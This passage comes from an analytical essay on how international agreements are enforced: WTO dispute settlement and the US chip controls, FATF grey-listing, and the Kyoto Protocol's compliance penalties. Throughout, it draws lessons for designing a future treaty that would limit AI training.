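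Arbitrators can decide appeals quickly. The first two appeal arbitrations after 2019, one of them under a separate agreement between Turkey and the European Union, took no more than 90 days (Pahis 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). In July 2025 an arbitration award went against China in a dispute with the European Union over patents for technologies such as 5G. China, a major power, had accepted binding judgement in an important technology dispute, although the European Union is still monitoring whether it complies and has opened a second case about related practices.

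The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Members had filed 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the loss of the Appellate Body, but that is about eight a year, compared with about 24 before. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

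Authorized retaliation can still put pressure on a government that has not blocked a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. In March 2026 Indonesia asked to retaliate against the European Union by $2.8–5.6 billion a year over its rules on palm-oil biofuel, according to World Trade Scanner's *Indonesia Seeks $2.8–$5.6 Billion Retaliation Against EU in Palm Oil Dispute*. The European Union objected to the amount and sent the matter to arbitration, during which Indonesia may not retaliate (EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026)). Three weeks later the European Union amended the rules. It had been reporting on its plans to comply before Indonesia's request, so the threat may only have sped up the change.

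### The tariff increases of 2025

In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, often above the ceilings it had promised and at different rates for different countries. According to Howse, these tariffs conflict with both of the WTO's basic tariff rules. The WTO estimates that measures linked to developments since early 2025, including bilateral and global actions on security grounds, cover 12.9% of goods imports by the G20 group of large economies, or $2.35 trillion.

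To retaliate lawfully, a country must win a case, wait for the compliance period to end and obtain authorization. The United States can stop this process by appealing a panel report. Some governments retaliated without authorization, but Howse considers the response modest overall. Many preferred to negotiate because further tariffs would have hurt their own consumers and risked a larger American reply.

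Brazil is challenging new American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its products at the WTO. It asked for a panel at the meeting on 24 November 2026, and the United States objected, which it can do only once. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, and might win, but it cannot force the United States to let the ruling take effect. A meeting of the WTO's General Council that autumn ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

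Negative consensus stopped defendants from vetoing their own punishment, but one large member could still disable the system by blocking the appointment of judges. An AI agreement with a tribunal would need to appoint judges by majority vote or let them serve until their replacements take office. Neither rule would force a powerful country to obey, but the other members would at least have a final ruling and a right to retaliate.

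### National security and the American chip controls

GATT's Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including trade that supplies a military establishment and "war or other emergency in international relations." Governments have sometimes interpreted these security interests very broadly. Howse recalls that Sweden restricted imports of shoes and boots in 1975, arguing that a minimum of domestic production was vital to its defence.

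The United States maintains that each country alone decides when the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, then accepted Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine because relations between the two countries plainly amounted to an emergency. In 2020 another panel accepted Saudi Arabia's measures against Qatari companies during a diplomatic rupture, but not its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because that failure had no plausible connection to security. In December 2022 panels rejected American security defences of tariffs on steel and aluminium and of a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. The United States appealed those rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals.

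That same month, China complained to the WTO about American controls on exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists China's claims, which include discrimination and illegal export restrictions. China's commerce ministry argued that the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022). An American spokesman told Reuters that the WTO was not the right forum for national security issues, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*.

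China could have asked for a panel from February 2023, but USTR lists the case as pending and records no panel. China has not explained why it left the case there, so its reasons can only be guessed. It may have seen little value in winning, because the United States could block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members, while losing would have confirmed that the security exception covers chips. China also restricts exports of strategic materials, so it may not want a tribunal to narrow an exception that it could need itself.

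The United States would have a better defence for chips than it had for steel. Advanced chips have obvious military uses, and past rulings depended mainly on whether there was an international emergency, so the clause on military supplies is largely untested. South Korea obtained a panel in 2020 over Japanese export controls on materials that its chipmakers needed. According to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*, Japan replied that it was preventing diversion to military use, and the United States urged the two to settle outside the WTO's courts. They did so in 2023, when relations improved.

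In an AI agreement, the security exception would probably help members that withheld chips from a violator, because they could defend the restriction as a security measure. It would also help the violator, because a government that broke a limit on training could call the system essential to its national defence. For the most capable systems, that claim would often be true. An agreement meant to restrain those systems would need to omit the exception or define it very narrowly, and governments have refused to do either for far less important goods.

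### Putting AI rules in trade agreements

A rule on the safety of AI training would fit badly into ordinary WTO enforcement, even with a working Appellate Body. A complainant has to show a loss of trade, and a reckless training run may cause no exporter any loss. Because retaliation must be equivalent to the trade lost, it would be close to zero, however great the danger. An AI agreement would need a schedule of penalties that did not depend on trade losses. Compliance would also be harder to define. A government can repeal a labelling law, but if it has finished training a forbidden model, it has to delete the model and prove that no copy remains. A government could also hide a training run, whereas trade cases mostly concern published laws and tariffs. WTO panels may request information, but they have no inspectors to look for a hidden run.

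Trade agreements already contain some AI provisions. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, commits its members to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. That wording is so weak that a member would be unlikely to lose a case under it. Many trade agreements contain firmer rules that limit regulators. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it in the country, though a regulator can demand the code for a specific investigation. A law requiring inspection of every frontier model's code before release might conflict with such a clause. An AI agreement should therefore take priority over these clauses where they conflict.

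Proposals to add binding AI duties, such as an obligation to enforce domestic safety law, can draw on experience with labour rights. The United States brought a case under a Central American trade agreement accusing Guatemala of failing to enforce its labour laws. In 2017, nine years after unions first complained, the panel found failures at several workplaces but rejected the case because the United States had not proved a sustained pattern affecting trade. An AI chapter with the same test would probably fail in the same way.

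The USMCA has a faster alternative. If workers at a Mexican factory appear to have lost their right to organize, the United States can delay the final customs settlement on that factory's goods as soon as it requests a review, and can later impose penalties on them. Many cases have ended within months with new union elections or back pay. Unlike the WTO process, this procedure puts pressure on the factory while the case is pending, and it spares exporters who did nothing wrong. An AI version could target a particular developer or data centre. It would work best where the developer needed imported chips or foreign customers, since the Mexican cases also depend on Mexico's heavy reliance on the American market.

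Trade agreements could also require countries to join and obey a separate AI treaty, much as some already require compliance with the Montreal Protocol. Such a clause could give small and middle-sized economies that want access to a large market a reason to join. Adding AI obligations to the WTO's own rules would be far harder, because its members have let even their long-standing ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapse. The United States and China have no free trade agreement with each other to which they could add an AI chapter.

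## Public lists of deficient countries: the Financial Action Task Force

Governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It later added standards against the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Three times a year it publishes the names of countries that fall short, and banks and investors react to the listings. The FATF has no court and authorizes no penalties, whereas WTO enforcement needs judges to find a violation and then a government willing to retaliate.

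The standards are not a treaty and are not legally binding. The FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries, but nine regional bodies extend its network to more than 200 countries and territories. Countries outside the network can end up on the same lists as members. Under the FATF's (2024) procedures, a country becomes subject to review if it belongs to neither the FATF nor a regional body, or if it won't publish its evaluation on time.

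### From standard to list

The standard consists of 40 Recommendations. Under them, governments should, among other things, make money laundering a crime and require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Officials from other countries assess each country in what the FATF calls a mutual evaluation. They study its laws, visit it and award two sets of grades, as Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains. For technical compliance, they rate the country's laws and institutions against each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country that has good laws but doesn't enforce them should do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

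Very poor grades lead to referral to a review group. The FATF refers a country that meets any one of four tests:

- 15 or more Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant
- three or more such ratings among six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions
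- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two rated low
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

Any delegation can also nominate a country, for instance because it has seriously weakened its laws since its evaluation.

If the FATF treats a referred country as a priority, the country first has an observation period, generally a year, to fix the problems. If problems remain, a regional group of reviewers draws up an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF seeks a commitment from the country's political leaders. It then adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring," known as the grey list. Iraq's evaluation was complete in November 2024, and the FATF listed the country in June 2026.

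If a country's leaders refuse to commit, or the country makes too little progress, the FATF can ask its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers and payments from that country. In the worst cases, it calls for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings with the country. This second list, the black list, is formally called *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (FATF, 2026).

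To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and host at least five reviewers, normally for two days. The reviewers check that the reforms are working and that ministers intend to keep them. The FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024, found its plan substantially complete in June 2026, and removed it in October 2026 after a visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

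### How a listing becomes expensive

The FATF imposes no sanctions on countries on its grey list. It does not ask banks to apply enhanced due diligence to them, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. Any harm to a listed country comes from how others react to the listing.

Some of those people are regulators. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to consider the grey list when assessing business relationships, though it acknowledges that the FATF has not called for extra checks. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks must consider how well a foreign country controls money laundering before they handle payments for its banks. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, based largely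 on the FATF's, and legally requires extra checks on dealings with them.

Banks also have their own reasons to be careful. Canada's TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties after processing more than $400 million for a money-laundering network without reporting it promptly, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). Fear of such penalties can lead a bank to close an account that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large bank earns $300,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a bank in a small country. Checks cost $100,000, and a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine adds an expected cost of another $100,000, which leaves a profit of $100,000. After the country is listed, the large bank spends $150,000 on checks and doubles its estimate of the risk. The account now loses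 $50,000 a year, so the bank closes it, though it would have kept an account that earned $30 million.

In the terms used earlier, listing raises c, the chance that somebody carries out the threat, because thousands of firms act separately in their own interest. Governments don't have to give up trade to enforce the standard, and ministers can't stop the banks as a diplomatic favour. But nobody sets the size of the loss, so the FATF can't reduce it for a country that is cooperating. The loss falls on exporters, migrants sending money home and small banks, whether or not they had any part in the government's failure.

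### Estimates of the cost

The largest well-known estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They compared capital flows into 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. When a country was on the grey list, its capital inflows fell on average by an amount equal to 7.6% of GDP. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and similar flows all declined.

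Other studies have found much smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle, 2009) looked for changes in banking flows to and from tax havens around the dates of early blacklists and found no consistent effect.

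The studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest, because they measure different things and some clients chose Kudrle's havens precisely for their light scrutiny. Still, 7.6% of GDP is a very large effect for a list that requires almost nothing of banks. Countries are often listed during wars, coups or banking crises, which drive away capital anyway, and statistical controls may not remove all of that effect. Comparing flows before and after a listing could also miss part of the damage, since evaluations are published long before the listing and investors may leave early.

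The average effect may not apply to a particular country. The FATF listed Vietnam in 2023, yet foreign direct investment there grew that year and again in 2024. Companies moving factories out of China had strong reasons to choose Vietnam, and extra paperwork at the bank did not outweigh them. Listing probably raises the cost of foreign payments in most cases and reduces investment considerably in some. It is a greater threat to a poor country with few foreign banks than to a manufacturing centre.

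### Whether listed countries reform

Countries' reforms are easier to observe than the economic cost of being listed. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in line with the FATF's standard. Listed countries did so faster, especially those with closer ties to international markets. Those ties should have mattered less if listing worked mainly through embarrassment.

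Her detailed example is Thailand, which the FATF moved to the harsher list in February 2012. Within about a year, Thailand had passed the laws the FATF wanted. Foreign banks were asking Thai banks more questions, so the Thai banks pressed their government to act. American wine and furniture makers had played a similar role in the WTO's meat-labelling dispute.

Morse's comparison is better evidence than examples of countries that reformed after listing. But the FATF selects countries for their bad grades, and those countries have more reforms left to make. Some of the pressure also comes with advice and training from regional bodies. And she measured whether countries passed a criminal law, which is the easiest part of an action plan to complete.

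### The lists in 2026

The grey list shrank during 2026, and the black list did not change.

| Meeting | Added to the grey list | Removed from it | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) reports the February changes to the grey list, and the FATF (2026) announced the June changes. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) names 22 jurisdictions. After the October removals from those 22, the grey list consisted of Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela,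 Vietnam and Yemen.

Most countries on the list make progress. In February, 14 of the 21 that reported had advanced their action plans, according to Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026). Vietnam's plan is overdue, and the FATF will consider "next steps" if the country does not improve by February 2027.

The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It calls only for enhanced due diligence for Myanmar, but has threatened countermeasures if the country does not make further progress by February 2027. Iran sent the FATF three reports in 2024 and two in 2025, but still has not brought its law on terrorist financing into line. Other sanctions had already cut Iran and North Korea off from most foreign banks, so the call for countermeasures added little. Like the trade ban in the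 Montreal Protocol, a public list puts the most pressure on a country that does a lot of business abroad and wants to keep it.

### Russia: suspended but never listed

In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership. It kept the suspension in place in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Suspension keeps Russia out of meetings but does not require banks to do anything. The FATF has never put Russia on either list, because other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, resisted, according to *EU will add Russia to blacklist*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET citing Politico.

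The FATF's voting rules allowed members to block a review of Russia. If a regional group of reviewers agrees on a proposal about a country, the proposal goes forward unless the wider membership agrees by consensus to change it. This resembles negative consensus at the WTO. But if the reviewers disagree and the full membership cannot reach consensus, the existing situation continues. Public statements also need consensus. A country that has failed its evaluation is already under review, so without consensus the review continues. Russia was not under review, so its opponents needed consensus to start one. Brazil, China, India and South Africa are all members, and an objection from any of them could have been enough to prevent it.

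There is a reasonable case for leaving Russia off the lists, which are supposed to measure defences against illicit finance. Banks may take them less seriously if governments use them to punish a war. But Ukraine's case for listing Russia concerned finance as well as the war. Its finance ministry said in 2024 that Russia's partnership treaty with North Korea, a black-listed country, was reason enough, Мінфін reports.

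The European Union eventually put Russia on its own high-risk list, which requires EU banks to run extra checks on transactions with Russian companies. The effect is probably modest, since EU sanctions had already restricted most of that business. A FATF listing would have had more effect on banks in countries without sanctions. Russia's case is therefore weak evidence of how much a FATF listing would have harmed it, but it shows that a country with influential supporters can avoid one.

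### The United States: a low grade without a listing

Criminals often hide money in companies whose real owners, called beneficial owners, are not on record. The FATF expects governments to be able to find out who these owners are. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States a low rating for how effectively it did this. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies began to report their owners to the Treasury in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, which had by then filed about 15 million reports. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and promised to delete information already reported by Americans, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*.

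Evaluators had visited the United States that March. The FATF adopted their report in October and published it on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion article that quotes the report at length, describes their findings. Ownership transparency again received a low rating. The reporting rule now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, whereas the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, and the evaluators saw no demonstration that the risks justified so narrow a scope. They also gave a low rating to supervision outside the financial sector, because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering.

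The United States did well in the rest of the report, scoring high or substantial on the other nine outcomes and complying fully or largely with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. According to ABC Color, it recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets between 2021 and 2025. The FATF placed it in enhanced follow-up, which is closer monitoring for countries with important weaknesses, and did not refer it to the review group that handles listings. The main tests for enhanced follow-up and for referral show how far the United States was from a referral.

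| Measure | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the review group | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated below largely compliant | 5 partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 | 10 |
| Outcomes rated low | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate | 6 moderate | 9, including 2 low | 2 |

The United States stayed off the grey list under the rules as written. The tests count low grades but do not weight them by how much harm each weakness does abroad. Anonymous companies in the United States, the world's largest economy, count as one low grade, although they can hide far more money than all the failings of Papua New Guinea's government combined.

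The FATF has given the United States three years to correct the main deficiencies, and one required action is to remove the exemption for Americans. A country that doesn't complete its actions in time automatically faces further measures, which can include public criticism (FATF 2022). The Treasury has so far used the evaluation as good publicity, issuing a press release a month before publication with a headline about the FATF's recognition of the American system.

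Another delegation could nominate the United States for review, but again the members would need consensus. Listing the United States might also achieve little. Banks can drop a small country's accounts because those accounts earn little, but a bank that stopped dealing with the United States would lose access to dollars. American regulators also impose many of the fines that make banks take the listing of other countries seriously. This is a serious problem for proposals to copy the FATF for AI, because the United States is one of the two countries that matter most in AI.

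### Laws passed for show

Governments may pass laws they don't intend to use, because being listed is damaging and reviewers can check a law more easily than a prosecution. Iraq may be an example. It left the FATF's monitoring in 2018 and returned to the grey list eight years later, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*. Its new plan includes more investigations and prosecutions, and effective penalties. But Iraq has also faced war and political crises, and the FATF has raised its expectations since 2018, so the relisting may have other causes.

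The main safeguard is the second set of grades, for which reviewers now ask for convictions, confiscated money and working supervision. The October removals depended partly on such results. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, Monaco had increased its seizures of suspected criminal property and Bulgaria had improved its money-laundering investigations. Governments can inflate these numbers too, for example by prosecuting many small cases, but that takes more effort than copying a model law.

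In an experiment for *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in over 180 countries. They asked for a company whose owner would stay hidden. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for the proper identification that the international standard requires. But firms in tax havens, which had faced years of pressure from blacklists, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The pressure seems to have changed practice in the havens, and much of the remaining non-compliance was in countries that nobody was threatening to list.

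### Banks dropping customers in poor countries

Banks are de-risking when they close accounts wholesale instead of checking which customers are risky. A 2015 World Bank survey found that about half of the banking authorities it questioned had seen a decline in the accounts that foreign banks hold for local ones, and the Caribbean appeared to be the worst affected region. Listing explains only part of this decline, because many of the accounts were already barely profitable. Listing is meant to curb money laundering, but it can make some payments much harder for investigators to trace, because they move to cash and informal dealers when accounts close.

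The FATF tells banks to judge customers individually and not to disrupt humanitarian aid or remittances. In June 2026 it changed its Recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that the sanctions don't block humanitarian assistance. Neither step changes the calculation in the earlier example, because advice to judge customers individually gives a bank no reason to keep an account that loses money.

### Listing countries that had no vote

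None of the 18 countries on the grey list is a member of the FATF, so none had a vote on the standards or on its own listing. Members can be listed too. The FATF (2023) grey-listed South Africa, a member, at the meeting that coincided with Russia's suspension, and removed it in October 2025. Rich territories such as Monaco and the British Virgin Islands have also been listed, but the effectiveness ratings favour countries with money and trained investigators. The Tribune reports that 84% of the effectiveness ratings given to the world's least developed countries were low. At that rate, an average country in the group would have nine low ratings out of 11, and six are enough for a referral.

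The FATF has responded by changing which referred countries it reviews first. It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). The rest go into a pool, where their regional bodies monitor them unless the FATF decides to step in. A least developed country above the $10 billion threshold can also stay in the pool if the review group agrees that it poses no significant risk. If it doesn't stay in the pool, it normally gets two years of observation instead of one.

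These criteria should keep many of the poorest countries off the grey list and focus it on countries where more money is at stake. The standard itself stays the same, so a small country can remain deficient for years with little pressure to improve and perhaps little help. In October 2026 the FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, which would prioritize the reforms with the greatest effect. If they work as intended, a government with only a few investigators won't have to spend its time on rules for businesses it barely has.

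Changes to representation have been smaller. In June 2026 a new Global Strategy Group brought the chairs of the regional bodies together to advise the FATF. A guest programme also lets selected non-members attend as individual countries and join the discussion, though only members can block a decision. Jamaica and Nigeria joined Kenya in the programme in 2025 (FATF, 2025). Barbados, Namibia and Thailand took part in October 2026. Kenya is still on the grey list, and Namibia had left it four months before attending.

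## Penalties a member can escape by leaving: the Kyoto Protocol

A country cannot get off the FATF's lists by resigning, because the FATF lists non-members too. The penalties in the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, applied only to countries that stayed in it.

The Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over 2008–2012. Developing countries had no limits, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Each country with a target had a single emissions allowance for all five years, divided into one-tonne permits. A country that expected to exceed its allowance could buy permits from one that expected to emit less than its own.

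### The compliance committee

Governments agreed on the targets before they agreed on how to enforce them. They settled the main penalties in Bonn in 2001 and formally adopted the rules in December 2005. The UN climate secretariat's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism* ranks the system among the most rigorous in any environmental treaty, which is a fair assessment of the rules as written.

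The compliance committee has 20 members, who serve as individuals, not government delegates. Ten form the facilitative branch, which gives advice, arranges help and warns countries that seem likely to miss their targets. The other ten, who must have legal experience, form the enforcement branch. It decides whether a country with a target has broken the rules, and it imposes the penalties itself.

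A case can start with a report by the experts who review each country's data, or when a government raises a problem with its own compliance or another country's. Hearings are normally public, and the enforcement branch takes about 35 weeks to decide, or less if the case concerns permit trading. If its members cannot agree, a decision needs the support of three-quarters of them, including a majority of those from industrialized countries and a majority of those from developing countries. Under the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a country can appeal only a decision about its emission target, and only if it believes it was denied a fair procedure. The decision stands during the appeal, and three-quarters of the Parties voting must agree to send it back to the branch.

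The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee has no comparable powers; it meets in private and can only make recommendations. Under Kyoto, a government that lost a case also could not stall it by appealing, which is now possible at the WTO.

### The price of missing a target

Once the experts have reviewed emissions for the final year of a period, a country has 100 days to buy permits for any shortfall. If it is still short, the enforcement branch must apply three consequences:

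- It deducts 1.3 tonnes from the country's allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess emissions.
- The country has three months to submit a plan that explains why it missed the target and how it will meet the next one, and must then report on its progress every year.
- The country may not sell permits until it has shown that it will meet its next target.

Suppose a country has an allowance of 500 million tonnes for five years and emits 540 million. It buys permits for 10 million tonnes during the 100 days, which leaves an excess of 30 million. The branch deducts 39 million tonnes from the country's next allowance. If governments have set that allowance at 475 million tonnes, the country may emit only 436 million.

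The extra 30% works like interest on borrowed emissions, at about 5.4% a year over five years. That is less than the 10% a year at which a government might discount the future. If cutting a tonne costs $50 in either period, a country that misses its target by 30 million tonnes saves $1.5 billion. Cutting 39 million tonnes five years later costs $1.95 billion, which is worth $1.21 billion today at that discount rate. The country therefore gains about $290 million even if it makes all the extra cuts.

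Penalties can also come years after the period they cover. The protocol's second commitment period ended in 2020, but countries had until September 2023 to make up any shortfall, and the enforcement branch could act only after that. By then, the government that missed the target may have left office.

### Barrett's critique

Scott Barrett, the economist whose model of trade bans appeared earlier, thought countries would not carry out the penalty in full. He set out his objections in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* (2002) and developed them in later work.

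The deduction comes out of the next period's allowance, so its severity depends on a target that countries have not yet negotiated. A country receives a new target only if it consents, so one that expects a deduction can hold out for a larger allowance. If the invented country insists on 514 million tonnes instead of 475 million, the deduction of 39 million leaves it with the 475 million it would have had anyway. Barrett calls this a "phantom" penalty.

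The offender then has to carry out the punishment itself by cutting its emissions further. If the invented country ignores the deduction and emits 475 million tonnes, it exceeds its reduced allowance by 39 million. At the same rate, the branch would deduct about 51 million tonnes from its allowance for a third period. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeats Barrett's warning that a country could postpone the cuts indefinitely in this way.

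Barrett contrasts this with the WTO, where the injured country can retaliate. After the United States lost a case over steel tariffs it had imposed in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

Finally, a country can avoid the deduction altogether by refusing a target for the next period or by withdrawing from the treaty, since either way it has no future allowance to deduct from. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) argues that threatening to refuse a target is enough to win easier terms.

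The ban on selling permits is the only penalty that other countries impose. Barrett doubted that they would want to impose it, because excluding a large seller raises the price for every buyer. The ban also rarely matters, because a country that has missed its target is short of permits and seldom has any to sell.

The deduction makes more sense for a government that means to comply but has bad luck, such as a cold winter or a dry year for its hydroelectric dams. It can make up the missing tonnes later, with interest, and the delay does little harm to the atmosphere. The Chayeses thought honest failures like these were typical. The deduction does nothing about a government that has decided not to comply.

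An AI agreement that capped training compute and deducted any excess from the next year's cap would have all of these weaknesses. It would also be weaker than Kyoto in one way, because a country that exceeded its cap would already have the forbidden model by the time the deduction took effect.

### Penalties without an amendment

The deduction also had a weak legal basis. Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for compliance procedures with "binding consequences". Saudi Arabia proposed one in 2005, but the Parties adopted the rules by an ordinary decision and postponed deciding on an amendment. Two years later they agreed only to keep discussing it. Barrett therefore regarded the penalties as non-binding.

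An amendment would have taken effect only after three-quarters of the Parties had ratified it, and would have bound only those that had. A country expecting to miss its target could have refused to ratify it. To prevent this, the negotiators would have had to put the penalties into the original treaty, so that no country could accept a target without accepting the penalties for missing it. Fewer countries might then have joined, or they might have demanded easier targets.

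### Canada's withdrawal

Canada ratified the Protocol in 2002 with a target of 6% below its 1990 emissions. By 2005 its emissions were 25% above the 1990 level. Barrett recounts that the Liberal government that had ratified the treaty predicted Canada would exceed its target by 45% in 2010. The Conservatives, who took office in 2006, gave up on the target and later forecast an excess of about 29%. If Canada had accepted the same target for another five years, the deduction for a 29% excess would have required it to cut its emissions to 41% below the 1990 level.

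On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, returned from UN climate talks in Durban and announced that Canada was withdrawing. It was the first country to do so, according to DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011). Maclean's' *Canada out of Kyoto* printed his statement, which gave several reasons:

- The treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China, so global emissions would keep rising whatever Canada did.
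- Canada produced only 2% of the world's emissions.
- The previous government had signed without intending to meet the target and then done nothing for years.
- To meet the target in 2012, Canada would have to take every vehicle off its roads, or close down its farming and cut off the heat to every building.
- The alternative was to send $14 billion abroad, or $1,600 for every Canadian family, with no benefit to the environment.

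The $14 billion was what Canada would have had to spend on carbon credits from abroad, according to a Globe and Mail report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (2011). Some newspapers described it as a penalty, but the Protocol contained no fines. The money was the cost of complying, or G in the condition G < p × L. The penalty on the other side of the condition was a deduction from a future allowance that Canada never had to accept.

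Kent's complaint about coverage had some merit. The United States, Canada's main trading partner, had no limits under the treaty, so Canadian factories that paid for their emissions would have competed with American ones that did not. He also noted that the share of global emissions covered by the treaty had just fallen from under 30% to under 13%. The share fell partly because countries such as Canada were refusing new targets.

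Withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol takes effect a year after a country gives notice, and the first commitment period ended on 31 December 2012. China Daily (2011) reported that Canada therefore had to give notice by the end of 2011 to avoid the penalty. Canada left the Protocol about two weeks before the period ended. A longer notice period would only have made Canada decide earlier.

Canada could also have escaped the deduction by staying in the treaty and declining a second target, as Japan and Russia did. But leaving also spared it a formal finding that it had broken its commitment, which may be why the government withdrew. The withdrawal hurt Canada's reputation somewhat. *Hitting Bottom* (2011), a commentary in the Toronto Star, called it the country's lowest point in forty years of environmental diplomacy. But the other Parties had no penalty to impose on a country that left. Under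 the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country that withdraws faces the trade ban on non-parties.

*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* considers governments less likely to agree to penalties for staying outside a climate treaty. It suggests that if they did accept them, a treaty enforcing cooperation by all the main emitters might be attainable.

Most of the countries that stayed did well. Those with targets for the second period, 2013–2020, cut their emissions to an average of 22% below 1990 levels, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Emission reductions under Kyoto Protocol pave way for increased ambition*. But that average excludes the United States, Canada, Japan and Russia, which had no targets for that period, so it is weak evidence of whether the penalties worked.

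### Success with inventories and registries

The enforcement branch had much more success enforcing bookkeeping rules. To trade permits, a country needs a reliable inventory of its emissions and a registry, which is an electronic account of the permits it holds. If either falls short of the standard, the branch suspends the country from trading. The UNFCCC lists twelve cases before the branch, involving eleven countries, and most of the cases concerned problems with inventories or registries.

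Greece was the first country the enforcement branch barred from emissions trading. On 17 April 2008 the branch found that Greece lacked the institutions, expertise and staff to produce its greenhouse gas inventory on time. Greece submitted revised reports and plans in July and October, and the branch readmitted it on 13 November, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Canada came before the branch the same year for being slow to set up its registry, and the branch dropped the case once the registry was running.

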